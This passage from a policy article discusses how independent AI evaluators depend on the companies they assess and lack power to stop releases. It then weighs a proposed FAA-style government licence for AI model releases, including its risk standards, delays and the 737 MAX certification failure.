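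Assessors also depend on the companies that give them access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies provide it with access and computing tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings but acknowledged that fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The Indian Express also described a letter from more than 200 researchers calling for assessors to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

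None of the four OpenAI agreements gives an assessor the power to stop a release, and neither does METR's agreement with Anthropic. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a source of "additional evidence" for claims about a model. An assessor who finds a serious problem can warn the company and publish what the redactions allow, but someone else has to act on the finding. An assessment therefore need not delay a release, and a model could be on sale before the public reads the report on it.

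### A public licence

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. A public licence would give a government agency similar power over AI releases.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed giving a government agency a say in the release of AI models. The Decoder reported that he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He took the idea from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States.

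Requiring a licence would limit the chief executive's powers more than the other proposals would. He could still hold a model back, but if the agency refused a model, he could not release it by overriding his advisers, citing a rival or amending the company's framework. He would still choose his advisers and control much of the evidence the agency saw. If the licence covered only releases, he could also keep using a rejected model inside the company.

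The agency would need to decide how much risk to allow. Campos and colleagues explain that the FAA requires catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable standard, so officials would have to interpret a word like "unacceptable" much as executives now interpret "sufficiently", although the officials would not earn money from the release.

The delay could be long. Certifying Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years, and even a process ten times faster would delay a model by six months. That wait might be acceptable for a model near a dangerous threshold but hard to justify for a routine update, so the agency would need a quick way to distinguish the two.

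The 737 MAX also shows how a company can undermine a licence. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both fatal crashes. An AI regulator could have even more trouble checking what AI companies told it, because those companies employ many of the people who understand the models best and can pay them more than a government can. Officials could also misuse their power to grant licences, for example by delaying a model from a company that had criticised the government. The law could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing companies to appeal in court.
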